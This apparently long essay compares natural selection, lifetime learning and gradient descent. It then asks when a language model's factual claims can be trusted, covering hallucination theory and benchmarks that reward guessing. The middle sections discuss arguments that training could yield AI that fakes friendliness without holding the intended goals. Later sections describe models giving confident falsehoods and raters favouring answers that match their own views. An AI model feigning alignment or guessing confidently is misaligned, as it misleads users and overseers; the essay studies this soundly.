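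Most belief-forming mechanisms depend more on their subject than deduction does. *Rethinking Rationality* discusses studies in which people did far better on reasoning tasks when the information came in forms that would have mattered in our evolutionary past, so what looks like one general ability may depend heavily on how a problem is presented. Perception also depends on its conditions. Light bends as it leaves water, so someone on a riverbank who aims a spear straight at the fish she sees will tend to miss. Her eyes are working normally, but human vision evolved for locating things through air.

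The third premise is therefore ambiguous. If "works" means only that the mechanism produces conclusions in the new domain, the premise is often true but gives no reason to trust them. If it means that the conclusions are mostly true, the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. To support the conclusion without assuming it, we need a reason to think that whatever made the mechanism reliable in the old domain is also present in the new one. Schechter's point about simple rules is one such reason. The indirect bridge for science is another, since scientists can check their conclusions and correct their methods.

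### What selection did to values

Street argues that natural selection had an enormous influence on the content of people's values. Almost everyone thinks that their own survival matters and that they owe more to their children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and people's moral judgements on reflection would probably have been different too.

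She presents moral realists with a dilemma. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. If selection did favour true values, realists have to explain how knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce. A fire can burn a creature that fails to notice it, but independent moral truths don't seem able to do anything similar.

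Street thinks the "adaptive link" account is a better explanation. On this account, values help by connecting circumstances to useful responses. Parents who believed they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. This account is simpler because it doesn't need moral truths. It also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating members of other groups worse.

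If Street is right, values fail the second premise, because selection favoured these tendencies for the behaviour they caused and not for being true. Street argues that even if selection made reasoning reliable, it could not correct these values, because people can only assess some evaluative judgements by means of others. Valid reasoning guarantees true conclusions only when its premises are true.

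Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection favoured true moral attitudes against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma gives them no new reason to worry in either case.

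*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* questions the causal premise instead. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, an explanation of their moral beliefs that mentions only evolution, psychology and culture is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Biology alone therefore can't establish the causal premise. But this reply doesn't explain how evolved creatures came to recognise moral truths, which was Street's question.

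She directs her argument only at realists. If moral truths depend in some way on people's attitudes, selection could shape those attitudes without leading people away from the truth.

### Which mechanism produced the belief

All four steps of the argument for trust refer to "the mechanism", but we can describe the process that produces any belief more or less narrowly. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It first arose for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

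How reliable the process behind a belief appears depends on how we describe that process. Suppose a birdwatcher looks across a lake at dusk and concludes that she sees a heron. We could describe the process as using her eyesight, which might be right 99% of the time, as using her eyesight at dusk, which might be right 80% of the time, or as identifying a distant bird at dusk, which might be right only 55% of the time. The narrowest description is forming this belief on this one occasion, and that process is right either always or never.

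The argument for trust also depends on how we describe the mechanism. A description broad enough to include the new domain tends to weaken the second premise. For example, "drawing conclusions from visible traces" clearly applies to the palaeontologist's beliefs about dinosaurs, but it is too broad for us to say that selection made it reliable. Narrowing the description enough to secure the second premise tends to make the third false. Selection may well have made "judging antelope tracks in sand" reliable, but the palaeontologist isn't using that mechanism.

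Van Eyghen draws a related distinction between coarse and detailed beliefs. He thinks selection might favour a coarse belief such as "killing is wrong", but not a detailed one such as Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Many other principles would have discouraged killing just as well.

Evolutionary history can narrow the choice between descriptions of a mechanism by showing which of its properties led to its selection. Biologists could tell why leg-waving evolved in frogs because it is associated with noisy streams. If frogs had waved their legs equally often in noisy and quiet places, biologists couldn't have used this comparison to tell which of the two advantages explained the behaviour. Similarly, if two descriptions of a mechanism agree about every case our ancestors met, we can't tell from past success which one will hold in a new kind of case.

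It is then better to check some of the new conclusions by other means. The birdwatcher can row across the lake, and a palaeontologist can compare the tracks with fossil feet. If Street is right, people can check their values only against their other values.

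## Whether gradient descent resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime

Natural selection mostly acts on ways of forming beliefs, because children don't inherit their parents' beliefs. Gradient descent can favour a fact itself, because the parameters that hold it pass from one training step to the next. But training also produces ways of learning, such as a language model's ability to learn from its prompt, and in this respect it looks more like evolution. Researchers disagree about which comparison fits better, and this matters to them because they use the comparison to predict what goals a trained model will have.

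### The argument from contraception

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training an AI towards a goal doesn't produce an AI that wants that goal. They point to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured genes only for leaving more copies of themselves, yet produced people who use contraception. A critical essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, sets out the reasoning in three steps: evolution is analogous to a loss function, humans don't want to minimise that loss, and so AIs won't want to minimise theirs.

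The argument depends on whether gradient descent resembles evolution. If it is more like how a brain learns during one lifetime, then childhood is better evidence than evolution of how training shapes a network. A child who gets praise for drawing often grows up to value drawing, though perhaps for reasons other than the praise.

### Evolution as the designer of a learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, distinguishes natural selection, which changes the genes that shape how a brain learns, from the learning each brain does within its lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of selection. What it learned is lost at death, except for the fraction passed on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000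 times as fast as biological evolution.

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, modelled on the rapid rise of human civilisation. Pope thinks civilisation rose so fast because culture ended an enormous waste, and that AI developers have no similar waste to end. They train one large model and keep what it learns, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the learner. The meta-learning method MAML does have an inner and an outer process, and at first the inner one used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

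Pope also denies that people's indifference to genetic fitness is evidence about AI. One good reason to agree, at least in part, is that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection can act only on differences. A language model can learn from its training text what its developers want, so it doesn't face this obstacle, though it might still fail to adopt those goals.

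Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means AI with general, human-like intelligence. He compares the genome to the code that trains and runs a model, so evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who write that code. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained model's behaviour.

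Byrnes expects engineers to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so he thinks people can design them better than a search can. He grants that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is in a sense a learning algorithm that an automated search produced, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

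The experiments on in-context learning weaken the division of labour that Byrnes describes. When transformers were trained on enough regression tasks, gradient descent found a procedure close to ridge regression, though nobody had programmed one. An automated search can therefore produce at least a simple learning method.

### Training as evolution, prompts as a lifetime

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, makes the opposite comparison, in which pretraining corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to a human life. He starts from familiar contrasts between people and neural networks. A model needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person and has separate phases of training and use. Teaching it a skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset and can ruin another skill, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples.

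These contrasts disappear if training is compared to evolution. Evolution is also slow, draws on the experience of countless ancestors and can lose old abilities. In-context learning, like human learning, is fast and works from a handful of examples. Buckman adds that under certain assumptions the average change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so both processes move in the direction of locally steepest improvement. Gradient descent just computes that direction far more efficiently.

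A rough estimate of language exposure gives some support to the comparison with evolution. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer imagines a single chain of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day over 100,000 years. The chain would hear about 730 billion words, compared with the roughly 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. But a language model can often recite text from its training data, while the genes of the last child in the chain contain none of the stories her ancestors told.

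Buckman concedes that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could match, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. Training may therefore put more into the parameters than evolution puts into genes.

### Selective breeding

A third comparison is with dog breeding. A breeder chooses the conditions the dogs live in and the traits to select for, much as developers choose the training data and rewards. By contrast, nobody chose the standard for natural selection, and in lifetime learning, a child's parents can't change what her brain finds pleasant.

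On this view, it is a mistake to judge training by whether it produces a model that pursues low loss in every possible situation. Breeders tried to produce dogs that herd sheep or live peacefully with children, not dogs that want as many descendants as possible, and they often succeeded. But this success is limited to the conditions the breeders used, and nobody knows how a sheepdog with human intelligence would behave.

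Breeding is also much less precise than gradient descent. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and then choose whole animals, with their good and bad traits together, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to particular errors.

### The processes compared

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes that guide how a brain develops and learns | The brain | The model's parameters |
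| How much it can store | About 750 megabytes in the human genome | Far more than the genome | About 810 gigabytes in a model with 405 billion parameters |
| What happens to the results of learning | Death erases them, apart from culture | The brain keeps many of them | The parameters keep them unless later training overwrites them |
| What success depends on | Survival and reproduction over a whole life | Rewards and errors as they occur | The error on each training output |
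| What sets the standard | The environment | Largely the genes | The developers |

The storage figure for gradient descent is for Llama 3.1 405B and assumes two bytes per parameter. It is about a thousand times the size of the genome, but neither number measures how much useful information is stored.

Natural selection also gains information slowly. If one in four offspring survives to breed, selection can make any combination of genes at most four times as common in a generation, a gain of at most two bits. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, that natural selection could gain only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors, while gradient descent computes a correction to billions of parameters for each batch of text. They acknowledge that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks, because it can change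 how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture.

Gradient descent differs most clearly from evolution in the last two rows of the table. A false belief about tigers reduces an animal's fitness only if it changes the animal's behaviour in a way that affects how many offspring it leaves. Pretraining penalises particular outputs directly, because the loss rises whenever the model gives the actual next word a low probability, even if that word is an obscure politician's middle name.

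Both sides accept these differences but draw opposite conclusions. Critics of the evolution argument think such direct control makes developers more likely to get the goals they want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences make human-like values less likely. They argue that our ancestors needed to look like good friends, but a genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake it, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were the simpler solution. Gradient descent has room for a great many conversational patterns and is under less pressure to find the simple solution, so it could produce friendly conversation without producing genuine friendliness. This argument relies on the genome's limited storage to explain why people turned out as they did, and doesn't require gradient descent to resemble evolution.

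### How present success can favour later adaptability

Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can reward a benefit that has not yet arrived. To see how either could still improve later learning, consider an animal with two genes, g₁ and g₂, whose effects can each range from −1 to 1. They determine its fur and fat, relative to an average animal:

fur = g₁

fat = g₂ + b g₁

Here b is the strength of a connection through which the first gene also affects fat. More fur and fat are better in cold periods, and less of both is better in warm periods.

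After a long cold period both genes are at 1, so fat is 1 + b. A mutation that increases b makes the animal fatter, which helps it immediately. After a long warm period both genes are at −1 and fat is −1 − b, so a larger b makes the animal leaner, which again helps immediately. Selection therefore raises b in both periods.

Suppose b reaches 2. When the climate next turns warm, reversing the first gene alone changes fur from 1 to −1 and fat from 3 to −1. An animal with b = 0 would have to reverse both genes. The population now adapts to climate changes more easily, even though selection rewarded only the animal's present fur and fat. If the environment had favoured fur and fat independently of each other, selection would have raised b about as often as it lowered it.

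The connection b contributes to the animal's present fat and also determines how later changes in one trait affect the other. The weights in the house-price networks have the same two roles.

### Simulated gene networks

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) studied this effect with larger simulated gene networks. Each network turned an initial pattern of gene activity into an adult pattern, which the researchers pictured as an insect with four parts, such as front wings, back wings, antennae and a tail. Each part had four traits, and every target insect either had or lacked each part. There are 16 such insects, but the researchers counted only 8 because they left out one from each pair of exact opposites.

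Selection favoured three of these insects in turn. If the match between the adult and the current target runs from −1 to 1, the fitness of a network was

½(1 + match) − λ × cost

The cost depended on the connections between genes and was weighted by λ, which was zero in the basic version. The simulation followed a single genotype and kept a mutation only if it increased fitness in the current environment. With only one genotype, no lineage could outcompete another by adapting faster.

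Kouvaris and colleagues tested what a network had learned by giving it 5,000 random initial patterns and recording which insects developed. The table gives the results from their 2015 preprint.

| Condition | What the evolved networks tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes about every 2 generations | One compromise insect that matched none of the three targets |
| Target changes about every 4 million generations | The first target only |
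| Target changes about every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new insects from the same family |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the target | The new insects more often |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost on squared connection strengths | Much the same as with noise |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost on absolute connection strengths | The whole family |

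No rate of change was enough by itself to produce the whole family. At moderate rates, the networks at first got better at producing the three targets and the wider family, but then kept improving on the targets while getting worse on the rest, as an overtrained neural network does when it memorises its examples. Noise delayed this decline, and the penalty on squared strengths prevented it. The penalty on absolute strengths reduced the error on the whole family to zero.

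The two penalties differ in their effect on weak connections. Squaring the strength of a weak connection makes its penalty tiny, so many weak connections remain. A penalty on absolute strength grows by the same amount for each unit of strength, so connections that contribute little shrink to zero. In this simulation, the unneeded connections were those between body parts, which reflected coincidences in the three training insects. Without them, a network could combine the parts freely.

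Kouvaris and colleagues then held the connections fixed and let only the initial patterns evolve towards each target in the family. Networks that had evolved with noise or with either cost adapted faster than the basic ones, and the cost on absolute strengths helped most. But when the costs or the noise were too strong, the networks learned nothing useful.

In Sober's terms, the simulation involved selection of adaptable networks but not selection for adaptability. Selection favoured networks that fit their present environment well and had few connections. These networks were also adaptable because the researchers had built every environment from independent parts, which suits a network with few connections. Kouvaris and colleagues limit their prediction about sparse networks to cases where links between the parts are weak or unimportant. The simulation therefore supports the earlier conclusion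 that a learner generalises well when its existing inductive biases suit the problem.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) argues more broadly that selection on how an organism develops is equivalent to a known kind of learning, in which rewards strengthen useful correlations. If so, evolution versus learning is partly a false choice. But the equivalence covers only how connections change. A genome still holds less information than a brain, and children still don't inherit what their parents learned.

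### When survival depends on learning quickly

Selection can also favour learning itself if the young have to survive while they learn. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect. Grimmer models it by assuming that every failed task carries some chance of death. The probability of surviving childhood is then the product of the survival probabilities at each stage of learning, so its logarithm is a sum over all the stages.

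For example, suppose one animal's chances of surviving three stages are 50%, 90% and 90%, and another's are 80% each time. The first animal ends up more skilled, but it has only a 41% chance of reaching adulthood, against 51% for the second. Selection favours the second because it depends on survival through every stage, not just on final skill.

Grimmer shows that this quantity matches the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that scores a network at every step of learning instead of only at the end. He also argues that a Darwinian lineage follows a noisy gradient on log-fitness through the space of possible starting weights and learning rules. In his terms, ordinary training corresponds to a single lifetime, and only meta-learning across many training runs corresponds to evolution.

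Yet the training of in-context learners has the same form as his model of childhood. In the regression experiments, the loss summed the transformer's errors over the whole prompt, so a model that learned quickly from the first few examples had a lower loss. This is the best support for Buckman's comparison, since a single ordinary training run rewarded fast learning from a prompt.

A 2026 preprint in the journal eLife, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, describes an attempt to evolve networks that learn quickly by gradient descent. In each generation, a population of networks trained briefly on a task. The three that did best after training became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights their parents had before training, with random noise added. A parent's learning could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but not the weights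 they inherited.

One task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals, such as that a canary can sing. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' performance before training didn't improve, and their loss sometimes rose. But when the researchers trained them fully, the last generation reached the required accuracy in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The evolved networks didn't start with a lower loss, so something about their weights must have made them learn faster.

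The two reviewers nevertheless doubted how much this shows about evolution. One asked for a comparison with networks that train briefly, receive random noise and train again without any selection, to see how much the selection contributed. The same reviewer thought it implausible that a genome could carry a whole network's weights, and wanted the networks to evolve on a range of tasks before learning a new one. The evolved networks may have adapted to this one dataset without becoming better learners in general.

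The other reviewer pointed out that earlier researchers had combined evolution with learning in this way, beginning perhaps with Hinton and Nowlan in the 1980s. The reviewer added that the method closely resembles a 2020 version of MAML, and suspected that the result depends heavily on the settings. Each network trained for 100 passes per generation, just short of the 148 that the final networks needed. The evolved weights may simply have pushed the representations of all the items apart, leaving gradient descent with an easier problem. The preprint on eLife's site is the original version, not revised in response to these reviews.

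### The matrix of heritable variation

Geneticists have a counterpart to the tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input affects other outputs. The G matrix is a table of how inherited differences in traits vary together across a population. Lande's equation uses it to predict the effect of selection:

change in average traits = G × β

where β lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait.

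The animal with fur and fat shows how closely the tangent kernel and G are related. With b = 2, fur has a sensitivity of 1 to the first gene and 0 to the second, and fat has sensitivities of 2 and 1. A tangent kernel for the two traits would have the entries 1 for fur, 5 for fat and 2 for the pair. If the genes vary independently across the population, each with a variance of 0.01, G is the same table multiplied by 0.01. A breeder who selects only for thicker fur will therefore increase fat twice as much as fur.

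The tables match exactly only when all genes vary independently and equally. In a real population some genes vary a lot and others not at all, and selection uses up the variation it acts on. A breeder cannot select on a gene that is identical in every animal, while gradient descent can change any parameter that affects the loss.

The comparison also gives lazy and rich training biological counterparts. In lazy training the kernel stays fixed, as when selection draws on existing variation and leaves G unchanged. In rich training the kernel changes, as G does when b evolves. But similar equations don't guarantee similar long-run behaviour, and biologists still know little about how G changes over time.

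Selection may only weakly favour a G matrix that helps a lineage adapt, because the advantage is temporary. Suppose the environment changes every T generations, and one lineage adapts τ generations sooner than another. If the slower lineage's fitness is lower by s during those τ generations, the faster lineage has an average advantage of sτ/T. When s is 10%, τ is 20 and T is 1,000, the advantage is 0.2%.

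This small figure fits the common objection that selection for adaptability is usually weak. An immediate disadvantage of 0.2% would cancel the benefit of adaptability. Sexual reproduction also tends to separate a gene that makes useful mutations more likely from the mutations it helped to produce, so the gene doesn't spread with them. On this view, a mutation that improves adaptability usually spreads because it has some direct benefit, as larger values of b did. Exceptions are most likely in asexual organisms under strong selection.

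Gradient descent avoids the problem that sex separates genes, because it changes a single network whose parameters stay together. But it still doesn't favour changes that would only help later learning, because they don't reduce the current loss, apart from a small tendency for successive steps to favour gradients that agree. A trained network's adaptability should therefore usually come from features that already improve its outputs. In-context learning is the main exception, because it affects the loss directly.

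### Facts and ways of learning in the same weights

When a model trains on a sentence that names the capital of France, gradient descent makes that answer more likely, and the next step starts from the changed parameters. If a model has beliefs, this is selection on a belief, and Pope and Byrnes are right that evolution rarely does anything like it. Buckman's comparison better fits the procedure that predicts *Brandt* after *Ilka*. Training favoured that procedure because it gave right answers about names in general, much as selection could favour a forager's ability to learn which berries cause illness.

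Genes pass on how an animal learns, and its brain stores what it has learned. A neural network uses one set of parameters for both, so a single training step can change both a fact it has learned and how it will learn the next one. Selection on mechanisms or on beliefs alone therefore doesn't fully describe gradient descent.

The balance between using the context and memorising can also shift during training. In the experiments with handwritten characters, networks that had learned to use the context later relied on memorised labels, although their training had not changed. A genome has too little room to store most of what an animal needs to know, so evolution has to depend on learning. But a large network often has enough room to store the answers, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more.

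One can therefore ask which kind of selection produced each answer, rather than asking this of gradient descent as a whole. Only the forager who learned from illness could adapt to an island with different poisonous berries, and a similar change can be used to test a model. If the model's answer changes appropriately when the evidence in its prompt changes, the answer depends at least partly on a way of learning. If it stays the same whatever the evidence, training has probably fixed the answer itself.

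## Whether learned factual claims can be trusted

A language model may answer correctly whether or not its training texts state the fact, but the reasons for trusting the answer differ. Thousands of training texts name Paris as the capital of France, and gradient descent corrected the model whenever it gave *Paris* too low a probability. If the model is asked for the boiling point of a compound that no training text mentions, its estimate depends on how it generalises from other compounds.

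A model's trained range is the kinds of case in which training penalised its errors. Inside that range, training selected the answer itself, so the answer is as trustworthy as the standard that training applied. Outside it, the answer comes from the model's inductive biases, and trusting it requires evidence about those biases. One could argue that a mechanism selected for giving true beliefs in one domain deserves trust in another where it also works. Earlier experiments give reasons for caution, since models that had learned to rely on one source's tag also relied on that source's false statements, and a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not go on to learn Newton's law of force.

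Training can cover fewer questions than its subject matter suggests. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes experiments that adjusted a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Correcting a model on one form of a question may leave its answer to another form unchanged. Chalmers suggests that a model has no stable belief about a question if its answer depends on the wording. Asking the question in several ways is an easy check, though a consistent answer can still be false.

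### What predicting text rewards

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the texts on some question repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. A model that assigns these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns the truth a probability of 99% has a loss of 3.23, because it assigns only 1% to the myth that most of the texts repeat. Training would push the second model towards the first. If the context shows who is writing, a model can reduce its loss further, but only by predicting the answer that writer would give.

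Some people object that language models have no beliefs because they learned only to predict words and do not value truth. Chalmers replies that later training usually rewards true answers. He adds that even without such training, predicting the next word as well as possible may require generally true beliefs about the world.

There is a good case that training a model to predict text favours learning what is true. Much of what people write depends on how things are, so a model that has learned how tides behave will predict a tide table better than one that hasn't. Writers also observe the same world, so they agree when they are right, while their mistakes often differ. This may make the truth the easiest thing to predict.

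But training a model to predict text rewards it only for learning truths that help predict the next word. The Othello models, for example, tended to ignore differences between boards that allowed the same moves. A model's beliefs can also be generally true but wrong wherever most writers share a mistake. And a model could have a true belief without stating it. Knowing where Mars is may help it predict what an astrologer will write, but the best prediction is still a horoscope. Chalmers himself thinks training rewards truth imperfectly and that models can still be very unreliable.

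Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training on contradictory text favours the truth. In the main experiment, small transformers trained from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P(wrong)]

where the total covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The table also includes larger models, which trained on a bigger set of problems and faced new ones in the test.

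| Wrong solutions in the training data | Share, 86 million parameters | Share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Errors that one visible digit determines | Not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

Models shifted some probability from random errors to correct solutions, but not from errors that followed a consistent false rule. Networks with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth in the main experiment, though the measure understates any preference in very small models. The low scores in the last row may mean only that the models were less sure of the arithmetic, because they still preferred the correct solution to the wrong one the rule produced. As an exception to the second row, the correct solution's share was 55.6% when a consistent rule corrupted only the first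 multiplication in a solution.

The usual way of measuring such preferences exaggerates them. It compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, but if there are ten possible wrong solutions, each gets only a small share of the probability, so the correct one is easily more probable. By this measure, the model that scored 59.0% preferred the truth in 87.4% of cases. After correcting for this, Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that models reject more complex false systems more strongly.

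These experiments involve small models and mostly artificial maths, but they fit the argument about writers. Training may partly filter out mistakes that people make independently, while a myth that everyone copies resembles the consistent false rule. When false solutions that followed such a rule outnumbered correct ones, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20.

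Later training instead rewards whatever answers the graders accept, which favours true answers when the graders can recognise them. However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues on evidence that human raters prefer answers that match their own views. If a grader believes a myth, training on their ratings could remove a correct answer that the model had learned from text.

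### Why models state falsehoods

Perfectly accurate training text would not prevent all false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues explain them by relating the production of text to a simpler task, which is to classify texts as valid or not. Take a set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. In the classification test, half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. We can use any language model as a classifier by counting a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove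 that

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The proof considers the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a tenth of the errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it produces errors more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects some valid texts, calibration requires it to produce rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. It gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E, and the rest of this output must be errors.

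Suppose there are 365 plausible texts, each giving a different date for a woman's birthday, and the training data never mention her. One text is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each text a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as errors. This is wrong only for the valid text, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is ½. No text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is also 99.7%, since it names a wrong date 364 times in 365.

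A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be badly calibrated. Pretraining works against that because, whenever δ isn't zero, scaling up or down the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss.

### Facts that appear only once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) estimates how much is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Ada, three about Ben, and one each about Cleo and Dev. Two of the ten are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 20%. The reasoning is that any of the ten could have come last, and if Cleo's or Dev's had, it would have been about someone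 missing from the other nine.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess those it has never met. Let s be the share of training statements about people who appear once, N the number of statements, and E the number of wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier result to include questions and the answer "I don't know", and proved that with a probability of at least 99%,

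error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in its training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The table gives the exact bound for s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0.

| Training statements | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No useful bound |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

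The bound therefore comes close to 20% only for very large training sets. It is nearly exact there, because a calibrated method described by Kalai and colleagues has an error rate barely above s. *Innovation* (2026) strengthens the conditions under which falsehoods are unavoidable in the 2023 theory, and adds lower bounds on their rate.

There is more reason to trust what a model has learned if training penalised errors about it many times, or if it follows patterns that the model can generalise. Training text repeats the names of capital cities, so training penalised errors about them many times. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell correctly in sentences that weren't in its training data. If someone's birthday is missing from the data, training never corrected errors about it, and no inductive bias could supply it because it doesn't follow a pattern.

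### Tests that reward guessing

Developers try to reduce hallucinations after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers this way.

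"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a penalty for errors. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess that is 30% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

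*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. With the 9-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made clear that a guess would raise its expected score only if the guess had more than a 90% chance of being right.

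They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring with no stated penalty, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. With a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

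A different test from 2026 shows the same tendency to guess. Live in the Future reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April, it answered 57% of the questions on the AA-Omniscience test correctly, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate can't be a share of all the questions, since the model got more than half of them right. It is presumably the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. If so, a little under 39% of all its responses were wrong.

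### How much the theory explains

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The bound for facts that appear once assumes that each fact has one wording and that the right answers are random, so it doesn't cover every kind of error. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled out the word first counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a poor representation of the task, not to missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) likewise ask whether a model sometimes fails because it draws the wrong inference from relevant information it has.

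The argument about tests shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from this incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. An indirect effect is plausible because developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models. Measuring it would require developing similar models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they guess.

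Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes them to the transformer architecture and cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely if it answered only what it could from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Both claims can be true, because the proof is about what a model can learn and the reply is about a system that may decline to answer. The proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions people actually ask.

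There is some evidence that models could recognise when to decline to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But later training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

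### Answers the supervisors cannot check

Some answers, such as the prime factors of a large number, are hard to find but easy to check, so they require little trust in the model. The difficult cases are those where the people supervising a model can neither find nor check the answer.

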